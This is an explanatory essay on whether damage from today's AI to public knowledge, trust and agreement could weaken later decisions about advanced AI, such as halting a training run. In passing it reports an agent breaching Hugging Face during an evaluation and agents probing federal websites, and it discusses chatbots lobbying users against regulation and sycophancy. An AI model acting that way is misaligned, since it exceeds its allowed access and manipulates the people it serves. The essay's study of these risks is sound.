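# Could damage to public knowledge and trust from today's AI impair later decisions about advanced AI?

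## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and voters have begun to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that may be hard to undo, such as whether to pause development of the most capable systems or sign treaties about them. Good decisions depend on what people know, whom they believe and whether they can agree. Some researchers worry that AI already in use, such as chatbots and video generators, is damaging public knowledge, trust and the ability to agree, and that this will leave societies less able to make the biggest decisions about AI when they arise.

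One such choice is whether the government should order a company to stop training a new model after a safety test finds that the model has tried to break into computers outside the company.

A bill before the US Congress would create a power close to this one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying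 an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company already offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). It would probably not cover an alarming test of an unfinished model. It might also not cover an event that came to light two days before the bill was introduced, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that used an unreleased model.

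In practice, companies have done the stopping. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents acted in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It was the company's second halt in three months. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

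To decide the case well, officials would need to know whether the test result was real or a fault in the test, whether the model could do the same thing outside the laboratory, whether rival companies' models had the same tendency, and what a halt would cost. The company knows much of this and the government does not, so officials would at some point have to trust what others tell them. They would also face questions that no test can settle, such as how much risk is too much and who has the right to stop the run. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Enough of the public would also have to accept the order for it to stay in force once it began to cost money. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite,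 six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Such general alarm may not be enough to sustain the order, because support for halting a particular run depends on what people believe about that run.

### The terms

Public epistemics means how well a society finds out what is true, shares it and reasons from it. The research group Forethought, in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, uses "epistemics" for how people make sense of the world and work out what is true. Suppose a town's tap water is making people ill. Somebody has to test the water, the result has to reach every household, and the households have to believe it and boil their water. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Modern technology has made good information easier than ever to provide, as International Security Journal's *Exploring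 epistemic security* points out, but people must also respond to it.

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, spread and judge reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, linked it to crises, when a democracy has to coordinate quickly. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes a failure in Britain in 2024. Officials were slow to report the facts of an act of violence in Southport, invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and riots followed.

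Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on governments, media, science or companies. It differs from trustworthiness, which is whether those institutions deserve that trust. Seger describes how Metro Bank customers withdrew their money in 2019 after rumours spread on WhatsApp, although the bank was solvent. A real fall in its share price had made the rumours somewhat more credible. These customers trusted the bank less than it deserved. People can also trust a bank too much, as when they keep their savings in one that is failing. A fall in trust is therefore not damage in itself, because people may be responding correctly to an institution that has become less reliable. Seger also reports that only 43 percent of Britons believe their government is trustworthy, but this figure doesn't show whether the doubters are wrong.

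Easily made fakes can also erode trust in evidence. The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty person gains when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording might claim it was made with a voice generator.

Polarization takes two forms that can change independently. Issue polarization is disagreement over policy, as when two neighbours want opposite things from a planned bypass but stay on good terms. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other political side, as when a father shares most of his future son-in-law's opinions but objects to the wedding because of how the man votes. In the case of the halted training run, people who disagree over policy can still bargain about how long a pause should last, but those who despise the other side may reject the test result itself because of who announced it.

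Information overload occurs when people or institutions receive more material than they can check and weigh. A parent who misses a school closure announcement among two hundred group chat messages is overloaded, even if every message is true. Forethought quotes the economist Herbert Simon: "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, thinly spread attention makes it harder for essential information to reach everyone who needs it and tempts those who supply information to sacrifice truth to get attention.

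Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate, for instance by praising a hopeless business plan. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as a chatbot. This may weaken the unused skill; for example, drivers who always follow satellite navigation may never learn the way across their own town.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser later wrote, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who met the definition pictured too small a change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being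 across recorded history, and the transition after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. A program that drafts an office worker's letters would not qualify, because a transformative system would change work, wealth and power for nearly everyone. "Pre-transformative" refers to the period before AI changes society this much, and the worry is about harm that AI does in that period.

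### The decisions at stake

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought work, describes a period in which AI itself does research and compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. Such a period would bring "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". Governments already face some early versions of these decisions.

- Pausing training, or licensing models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would give the US government a veto of this sort. A government can lift a pause in a day, and a legislature can repeal a licensing law. Permission is sometimes harder to take back. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.
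- Banning AI that builds better AI, or banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described a bill for a permanent ban and a new cabinet-level department to police the industry. In law, "permanent" lasts until a later Congress changes its mind. A decision to allow such systems could prove final if they improved faster than people could respond.
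- Treaties. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, as Condon reported, and either could drop so loose a promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines far stickier agreements, in which two countries verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty that keeps running even after both have come to regret it.
- Responses to accidents. An operator can usually restart a system that it shut down by mistake. A system left running may do harm that no later order repairs, and officials may have only hours to choose.
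- The legal status of AI systems, including whether they have rights. Companies may build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows or agrees whether those systems are sentient. Rights are hard to withdraw once people have arranged their affairs around them, and an economy that depends on AI systems without rights would find it hard to grant them later.

Restricting AI is usually easier to undo than permitting it, but a country that pauses alone may lose a lead it cannot win back. Trump cited the American lead over China as the reason not to slow down. Some choices also become hard to reverse without anyone intending it. Early decisions about the internet's technical protocols and the legal liability of websites still apply, and the rules governments are now improvising for AI agents could last as long.

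### Three ways to decide badly

A society can act too late. In the training run example, the warning sits in a queue of other warnings, or officials spend months checking whether it is genuine, and by then the company has finished and released the model. Information overload contributes most directly to this failure. People who study AI risk use "warning shot" to mean a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. It can only do so if someone notices it among the other warnings in time.

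A society can also act promptly on a false belief. It might halt a harmless model because of a fabricated leak, or approve a dangerous one because a chatbot's confident summary of the evidence left out the important finding. Hurry makes such mistakes more likely, so speeding up decisions to avoid acting too late can cause them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

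A society may also be unable to act together. Even if enough people know the truth in time, the order can fail because half the legislature will not support anything the other half proposes, or because companies expect the next government to cancel it. Low trust and affective polarization matter most in this kind of failure. CSER warns that collective action becomes less likely when a community shares no belief about the nature of a crisis or about whether a proposed response would work. Agreement alone is not enough, though, because a public can agree and still be wrong.

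### The four links

For damage from today's AI to impair later decisions about advanced AI, four claims have to be true.

1. AI does damage now. It lowers trust in institutions that deserve it, deepens polarization, spreads false beliefs or overloads people with material. If trust was falling for older reasons and AI has added little, the worry stops here.
2. The damage worsens collective decisions. A more distrustful and quarrelsome country might still decide about as well as before, if its courts, civil servants and scientific bodies go on doing most of the work.
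3. This holds for decisions about AI. A vaccination campaign needs millions of people to act on what they believe. A decision to halt a training run may need only a few dozen, and what the wider public believes might hardly touch them.
4. The damage lasts until the decisions are made. People may learn to discount fakes, or better tools may repair the harm first.

The worry depends on all four claims, so it fails if any one of them is false. Suppose someone gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true, provided that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a person can find every claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Each claim could also be true only to a small degree, and the combined effect could then be real but too small to change any decision. If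 the major decisions about advanced AI come soon, the damage need not last long to affect them, but it will also have had less time to build up.

If a step in the chain does not hold, other reasons for concern remain. False beliefs about medicines, for example, do harm whether or not they affect AI policy. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR means "global catastrophic risk"), Seger (2023) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle its crises is rising, so a society could fall short even if its epistemic security stays the same. Evidence against damage from AI would not refute that argument.

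### Risk factors

People who have this worry often describe the damage as an "existential risk factor", an idea that the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Precipice* (2020). An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or, for example, a tyranny that never ends. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls something that makes one less likely a security factor. Ord took the approach from public health, where researchers can ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease.

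The same subtraction works for existential risk. A factor's contribution is the total risk as things stand minus the risk that would remain without that factor. Ord's example is war between great powers. He puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might cut it by as much as a tenth, which is more than one and a half percentage points. That would be more than all natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, combined.

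Damage to public epistemics would be a risk factor in this sense if it made societies more likely to mishandle something that could end in existential catastrophe. The four links form the argument that it does so through decisions about AI. The term "risk factor" does not specify the size of the effect. If AI improved public epistemics instead, the improvement would count as a security factor by the same subtraction.

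There are three positions in this debate. Forethought and others hold that AI's early effects on public knowledge and trust could compound, so that damage done now would make later decisions worse. Sceptics hold that AI has changed what people believe, and whom they trust, much less than others fear. Optimists expect AI to leave the public better informed by making it much easier to check claims and understand evidence.

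## The argument that damage done now will weaken later decisions about AI

The argument began in research on crises and was later extended to AI policy. In 2020, Seger and colleagues started from the claim that a democracy cannot act together on a pandemic or climate change unless its citizens can get reliable information. They held workshops to trace how invented but plausible crises could go wrong, and they identified three weaknesses besides information overload. Adversaries and people who blunder can interfere with decisions more easily than in the past. Insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges their views. New technology for producing and sharing information makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

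In International Security Journal, Seger gave the example of a person who receives a text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest large city, and whose first thought is that it could well be fake. After months of alarming posts, many of them from automated accounts, this person can't tell whether the warning is genuine. The damage to trust happened earlier, in ordinary times, but it leads to deaths only when a genuine warning arrives.

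Seger argues that such damage hinders the response to a crisis in several ways. People who receive conflicting information tend to reach conflicting conclusions, so they do not act together. When people stop trusting experts, officials lose the channels they would use to organise a response. Distrust of outsiders makes it harder for groups and countries to cooperate. Before a crisis, bad information can also make new threats harder to spot. Somebody could even use it to draw attention away from something else, for instance by spreading warnings of nuclear war.

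In September 2025, Demos, a British think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security ran a new round of these exercises with thirty experts. Seger describes one scenario in which hostile states spend a long time feeding the public exaggerated stories about British banks. Thieves then take small sums from some real accounts. People read the thefts as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurance stops working. Customers rush to move their money, overloading banking systems. When one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes the rescue as confirmation that everything is collapsing.

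An exercise like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is, because its writers chose every step. Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19. But Seger and colleagues published their report in October 2020, well into the pandemic, so the publication date alone does little to support the claim.

### Why a small decline could matter

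Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, applied the idea to AI policy in 2020. He wrote about persuasion tools, which help someone change other people's minds. Some already existed, such as software that tests which version of an advertisement works best, and the algorithms that choose what people see in a news feed. He expected others, including chatbots that a company or government could retrain to push a view, and "coaches" that would follow a conversation and advise a recruiter on what to say next. He thought these tools could become powerful well before AI could do most human work, because persuasion does not require general intelligence and software can learn from millions of conversations, which no human propagandist can do.

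Kokotajlo guessed that the tools would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that societies would end up somewhat worse at working out what is true. He did not expect the tools to drive the world insane, but he argued that even this decline would make societies worse at noticing and solving problems in general, including those of AI safety and governance.

He also concluded that if an AI system ever took control from people, the date that mattered would be the last day on which they could still have prevented it, which might come years before the takeover. Suppose that a dangerous system will arrive in 2040, and that a well-functioning society needs five years to recognise the danger, agree on rules and enforce them. It has to start by 2035, or by 2032 if confusion and distrust stretch the work to eight years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest decline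 in public knowledge and trust could leave a society less time before it has to start, just as faster progress in AI would.

Kokotajlo thought a decline limited to the people who work on AI risk, or to those they are trying to influence, would be almost as bad as one that affected a whole country.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) reached a similar view two years later. It suggests that if many groups used strong persuasion tools to advance different ideas, the world could splinter into communities that hardly talk to each other. People who knew this was happening might then trust every source less, including the credible ones that rival political camps still share. Cooperation would suffer because the camps would have no source of facts that they both trusted.

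In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, gave a reason why the decline might not stay modest. She credits many of the ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. Religions and political movements already compete for followers, and those that work hardest to recruit and keep people tend to grow. Their growth is limited because beliefs that clash with the facts are harder to spread, luck plays a part, and parents pass on their views imperfectly. Persuasive AI could weaken all of these limits, for example through a tutor that talks to a child every day and never departs from the group's beliefs.

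Small differences in how many members a creed keeps compound over generations. If a creed keeps 60 percent of its members' children, wins no converts, and its families have just enough children to replace themselves, it will have about 22 percent of its original following after three generations (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A creed that keeps 95 percent will still have about 86 percent. Over time, the beliefs with the highest retention make up more and more of the population, whether or not they are true.

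Fear could speed this up. Parents who believe that a rival group's AI might win over their children have a reason to let them see only approved material, and each group that does so gives the others more cause for alarm. At the extreme, Barnes imagined groups so isolated that they could no longer cooperate, or authoritarian governments that nobody could remove. People in such a world would handle dangerous technology badly, because their beliefs would depend on who had the power to promote them.

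Selection of this kind is slow when it depends on upbringing, and the main decisions about AI may come within years, so it would have to work mostly on adults to matter in time. Barnes acknowledged that persuasive systems would take several years to spread and have an effect, and so would matter only if AI advanced fairly slowly.

Kokotajlo replied in a comment under the essay that Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities and neglected mundane ones. He described a scenario for 2026 that involved no charming chatbots, using made-up figures for illustration. In it, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor with good software can do work that once took hundreds of people or more. AI also doubles the effect of propaganda, so that an hour a week of one-sided content moves a person four percentile points along the political spectrum instead of two. Kokotajlo considered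 that world really dangerous, although its technology would look much like what people already had. He asked for research to measure how the cost of censorship and the power of propaganda had changed over time.

### A rising requirement

Kokotajlo's and Barnes's arguments both depend on some decline. Seger's 2023 argument depends only on a rise in the "threshold level of epistemic security", the level a society requires. It does not depend on epistemic security being in a dire state today, or on the threats to it getting much worse.

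In this account, epistemic security has three parts: information has to be accessible, the environment where people find it has to be reasonably safe from falsehood, and people have to respond to good information when they meet it. This description comes from *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) interview with organisers of the conference where Seger presented the paper.

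Suppose epistemic security is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A society has a capacity of 60, and the crises it faces require 50, so it has a margin of 10 points. Over the next twenty years, its capacity stays at 60, but the requirement rises by one point a year to 70. The margin is gone after ten years, and after twenty the society is 10 points short, even though a researcher tracking its trust and knowledge would have found no decline.

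Now suppose AI lowers the society's capacity by 5 points at the start, to 55. With the requirement rising by a point a year, it overtakes capacity after five years instead of ten. If the requirement had stayed at 50, the loss would have done no harm. A small amount of damage, which Kokotajlo thought likely, is therefore more serious if Seger is right that the threshold is rising.

There are reasons to think that AI increases the knowledge, trust and judgement needed to make good decisions. A regulator can find out whether a chatbot writes good essays by reading some. But if a model has broken into outside computers, the regulator needs specialists to reconstruct what it did, and has to trust them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that when AI is driving very rapid change, leaders may struggle to choose between conflicting advice from AI systems, even if much of it is accurate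 and reasonable. They would need better judgement than their predecessors to make equally good decisions.

However, nobody has measured either the capacity or the requirement, and a single scale hides differences between crises. Responding to a pandemic requires millions of people to change their behaviour, whereas stopping a bank run may require one believable announcement within the hour, so a society could be well above the threshold for one and far below it for the other. The threshold argument is also not evidence that AI is doing damage, since the shortfall in the example arises even if AI does none. Under the same argument, gains in capacity become more valuable too, because if better tools raised the society's capacity to 75, it would stay above the requirement for the whole twenty years.

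### Unintended harms and deliberate attacks

Forethought divides the ways AI could worsen public reasoning into unintended and intended ones. Many of the unintended harms come from speed and volume. Technology may change so fast that even good tools cannot keep people up to date. As AI systems write and pass on more of what people read, attention-grabbing ideas may increasingly outcompete true ones. Plausible but wrong text accumulates in subjects that are hard to check, and realistic fabricated images and recordings make it harder to know which evidence is real.

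People may also become worse at dealing with the information they have. Rapid change could frighten them, and frightened people think less clearly. They may trust a poor AI tool because it arrived first and they got used to it. Some may get nearly all their information through AI systems that filter it heavily, leaving them with little in common with anyone outside their bubble. Others may hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they lose the ability to do it themselves.

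The deliberate attacks include tailored propaganda and AI models with a slight, hidden bias. An attacker can also target people's means of finding things out, by discrediting the institutions that would inform them or by burying an important fact under technicalities and a mass of readable but irrelevant reports. Governments or private actors could use AI to monitor what people write to one another and punish opinions they disapprove of. Many people would then keep their doubts to themselves.

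Accidental and deliberate damage to public knowledge could each confuse officials who are deciding whether to halt a training run after an alarming safety test. In the accidental case, news of the test gets out, and thousands of people ask chatbots what it means and post the answers. Most of the answers are fluent and some are wrong, and the officials' staff cannot sort them in time. In the deliberate case, the company pays for forty technical reports that mention the key finding only in passing, or a foreign government forges a recording in which an engineer admits that the test was rigged. The officials are equally confused in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better tools for checking and summarising might clear up the accidental confusion, but the forger will study those tools and look for a way past them.

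Forethought regards the two groups as ends of a spectrum. A company that trains a chatbot to maximize its profits may distort its users' beliefs without intending to.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers including Seger, groups the risks by mechanism instead. It describes three ways AI could cause a general decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

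- Persuasion and manipulation. People can misuse AI to sway voters or customers, to radicalise others or to escalate a conflict. It can also mislead without anyone intending it, as when a sycophantic chatbot confirms a user's mistake.
- Cognitive offloading. Yang and colleagues think that people hand over their thinking to AI in a different way from how they used earlier technologies, and that their own abilities could decline as a result.
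- Feedback loops. AI systems learn from what people write, people learn from what AI systems write, and AI systems learn from each other. The range of ideas that all of them draw on can narrow.

Each mechanism could strengthen the others. For example, a student who lets a chatbot summarise every article gets less practice at spotting weak arguments, so a misleading chatbot can persuade her more easily. She may then repeat its conclusion in posts that a later model learns from. Yang and colleagues call the result a compounding risk. If they are right, a study that measures one mechanism at a time could underestimate the total damage.

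They report that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, and say the loops may also lead to fragmentation, in which groups drift apart. If officials, journalists and the public all consulted similar models with the same blind spot, a country could agree quickly and confidently on the wrong answer about the training run. A fragmented country might fail to act on the right answer even if many of its people knew it.

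### Damage that people may not notice

These writers think the damage would be hard to notice because it would weaken the abilities people need to notice it. Forethought argues that people with good information and good tools for reasoning can more easily recognise further improvements, while people with poor ones are more likely to pick another bad tool or distrust a good one. Barnes suspected that there was a point of no return, after which persuasive systems would be so common that whoever controlled them could take over any effort to make AI truthful and use it for their own ends. An official "truthfulness" label, for example, might go to whichever chatbots agreed with the government.

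The damage might also occur without any single event that alerts people to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an erosion of shared knowledge that results from many small, sensible-looking uses of AI combined, none of which would cause it alone. Collective decisions get worse "without any single decisive failure". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will produce more information than people can check, and that people will come to depend on it completely in fields they no longer understand. They could then not tell a reliable system from an unreliable one without asking another system.

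Researchers may also start from the wrong baseline. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether a society whose reasoning has already declined could still recognise that its institutions no longer served people, and organise a response. If that decline has already happened, a study that treats today's society as healthy would miss it.

This part of the argument needs care because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. Surveys showing that trust is falling count as evidence of damage, but if surveys show no change, someone who is already convinced can reply that the damage has gone unnoticed. Forethought describes the same pattern in Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

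The argument can still be tested, because other people may be able to detect damage that its victims miss. Researchers can compare people who use chatbots with people who do not, or check whether a group's confidence still matches its accuracy. People also sometimes notice the damage themselves. A commenter on Forethought's article points out that a flood of convincing fakes may leave people correctly aware that they cannot tell what is true, although they would still struggle to make decisions.

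### How sure its supporters are

The people who developed this argument hold it with considerable doubt. Kokotajlo called his version speculation, and gave a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools would prove a more important cause to work on than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He expected some decline in public knowledge and trust, and doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it. He still thought people should find out how bad it would be, because a plan for AI policy that relies on a well-informed public will not work if the public is badly informed by then.

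Barnes thought the threat from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than that of more standard alignment failures. If the chance of existential catastrophe from those failures were 10 percent, the chance from persuasion would be about 1 percent. The comparison covers only the part of the persuasion problem that is separate from alignment. Barnes added that perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failure would also significantly involve society-wide persuasion.

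Barnes was also unsure that strongly persuasive AI would arrive early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI could make and follow long-term strategic plans. Barnes estimated a 15 percent chance of a system arriving that early that about half of people would come to trust above all other sources after talking to it. The estimate was 30 percent for a companion chatbot with as much influence on a typical user's opinions as a charismatic spouse, and also for an assistant that people relied on to filter their news. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". Barnes and Kokotajlo both wrote before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so neither could draw on experience of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

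Some of the best objections to the argument come from Barnes. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways to manipulate people. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for methods of mind control and had little success. Canvassing and political advertising seem to have small effects. Barnes also thought that most past alarms about declining public reasoning were mistaken, so a new one should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

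The recent work is more urgent in tone but makes no firm prediction. Forethought thinks that public reasoning could get much better or much worse, and that the early direction matters because either trend tends to reinforce itself. Yang and colleagues say that AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier technology, though not by default. They argue that humanity's ability to deal with AI and other dangers may depend on institutions that can withstand this kind of damage, so it may be critical to act before that ability wears away. This is a reason to take precautions even if a decline is unlikely, but how much precaution is justified depends on how likely the decline is, which Yang and colleagues do not settle.

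### From problems in general to this problem

Kokotajlo's central inference was that a society that gets worse at solving problems in general will get worse at solving the problems of AI. This is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about the problem, but it can fail because it assumes that decisions about AI rely on the declining abilities at least as much as other decisions do. Suppose a country gets 80 of 100 important decisions right in one decade and, after its public reasoning declines, only 76 of 100 in the next. The four additional mistakes might all concern AI, or they might concern diets and school reading lists, leaving decisions about AI as good as before.

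There are reasons to think that decisions about advanced AI depend more on public knowledge and trust than other decisions do. Engineers who hold false beliefs about bridges learn from it when the bridges fall down, but a society may get few chances to learn from mistakes about the most capable AI systems. Kokotajlo made a related point in reply to a reader who thought that public debate moves towards the truth in the long run. He agreed that this seems to happen in science, business and sports betting, but he saw little sign of it in religion or politics. Decisions about AI involve both technical and political questions. For example, evidence can settle whether a model really broke into outside computers, but how much risk a country should accept is a political question.

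AI policy is also unusual because people may use AI to think about it, for example by asking a chatbot whether the government should license chatbots, and the companies that supply the AI have an interest in the outcome. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies that face regulation have their companion chatbots plead with users and say they fear what the new rules would do to them. Few other industries could lobby the public through something that many people regarded as a friend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of the opposite problem, that people may respond to persuasive AI by becoming stubborn and refusing to take new ideas seriously even when the arguments for them are good.

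The damage would also have to reach the people whose judgement matters. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend on improving everyone's reasoning or only that of the clearest thinkers. If only the clearest thinkers matter, a confused public might do little harm. In one future Forethought sketches, powerful groups confuse everyone else and are then misled by the same bad information, because their own AI systems learned from it. In another, they keep accurate information to themselves. They might then understand AI well and still make decisions that serve only themselves.

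Finally, the inference assumes that damage makes decisions worse, but on a particular question it might push people towards the right answer. If the model in the halted training run really is dangerous, a public that distrusts technology companies more than they deserve would support the halt, and an exaggerated video of the test might win over a few more legislators. But that public would be right by luck, and no more likely to get the next decision right. It would also support halting a harmless model, and it would not believe the company's engineers when they had fixed the fault.

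## The argument that the danger is overstated

Sceptics mostly dispute the first link, the claim that AI is doing damage now. Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, did not bring the "tech-enabled Armageddon" that commentators had warned of for the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's people could vote. They add that decades of research on campaigns, advertising and news had given good reason to expect this outcome. They limit their claim to national elections in broadly democratic countries. Only some of their reasons apply equally well to a decision about AI, such as an order to halt a training run.

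### Persuading large numbers of people is hard

During the 2024 US presidential election, campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising alone. Yet the political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments in 2017, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Their nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero. Simon and Altay cite a later trial in which 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no difference in what those people knew, how polarized they were or whether they thought the election was legitimate.

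The explanation is that voters already have loyalties, often from early in life, and judge new messages by them. New information shifts their views a little, but the shift rarely lasts or changes how they vote. Even spouses seem to have little effect on each other's politics. Couples tend to agree because people choose partners who already share their views. If Simon and Altay are right, a companion chatbot as influential as a charismatic spouse, which Barnes thought possible, would have less effect on politics than the comparison suggests.

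Unlike an advertisement, however, a chatbot can answer objections. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots have changed people's minds in experiments, on topics such as conspiracy theories and vaccination. They doubt that the results carry over to ordinary life, because researchers paid the participants to talk and it costs a campaign more to get a voter into a long conversation than to show an ad. They also suspect that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts, which would make them worse at arguing for falsehoods, but they concede that a chatbot can select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

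The point about cost is weaker when people start the conversation themselves. Nobody has to pay for the attention of someone who asks a chatbot whether the government was right to halt a training run. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey of 46 markets in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI to get news, but they expect that figure to rise.

Party loyalty may also protect people less from persuasion on new subjects. A lifelong Democrat has a settled view of Republican tax policy but probably none about when a safety test should stop a training run. She may be easier to persuade on that question, or she may adopt the view of a politician she trusts.

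### Content needs an audience

A false story has no effect unless somebody sees it. During an election, people already receive more messages than they can follow, and most rely on a few familiar sources. AI can improve the quality of a stranger's video without making people trust the stranger more. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a polished one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

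People also look for material that suits them. Those who dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise them. A review by Budak and colleagues found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe seeks it out. The internet already holds more of this material than the fringe can read, so doubling the supply would probably not double what they read.

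Politicians and the media have far larger audiences than most makers of fakes. PolitiFact described how Donald Trump repeatedly told voters in 2024 that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote. He did not need AI to do this, and by October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Simon and Altay think that lying politicians, attacks on journalists and the intimidation of election officials threaten democracy more than AI does, and that worrying about AI distracts from these threats.

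These points are strongest for elections, which people expect and thousands of journalists cover. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages are circulating. That might be true of news about an unfamiliar AI model. In the first few hours after a leak, someone who searched for the model's name could find little except what strangers had just posted, and officials might be making their decision then. Once established news outlets had reported the story, the sceptics' argument would apply again.

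Relying on familiar sources also protects people only while those sources are sound. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of their work, giving it a credibility the operatives lacked.

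Politicians can also combine AI with the reach they already have. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack, because deception could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. The paper disputes the view that the quality of fakes, or the cost of making and spreading them, has mainly limited their use. If fear of lawsuits and reputational damage is the main restraint, it could weaken quickly once a few prominent politicians used deceptive AI and suffered no penalty.

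### Too distrustful, not too gullible

Simon and Altay draw heavily on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than they think others are. In his evolutionary account, if early humans had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until they were better off not listening. Communication survived because listeners check what they hear, an ability Mercier calls "open vigilance". They consider whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the arguments for it are good, and whether the speaker is competent and means well. The vigilance is "open" because the same checks let people accept surprising claims from a good source. For example, most people believe scientists about how the continents formed, although nobody could work it out from everyday observation.

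Mercier thinks that when people misjudge what they are told, they more often reject something true than accept something false. The research that Simon and Altay cite supports him. People favour their own beliefs over what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think themselves better informed. A meta-analysis that Altay co-wrote, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news.

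Suppose a woman reads 100 news stories, of which 90 are true and 10 are false, and misjudges a fifth of each kind. She disbelieves 18 true stories and believes 2 false ones. A class on spotting fakes then makes her more suspicious, so that she believes only 1 false story but disbelieves 27 true ones. Her mistakes rise from 20 to 28. The numbers are invented, but when most news is true, a little extra suspicion can easily cause more mistakes than it prevents.

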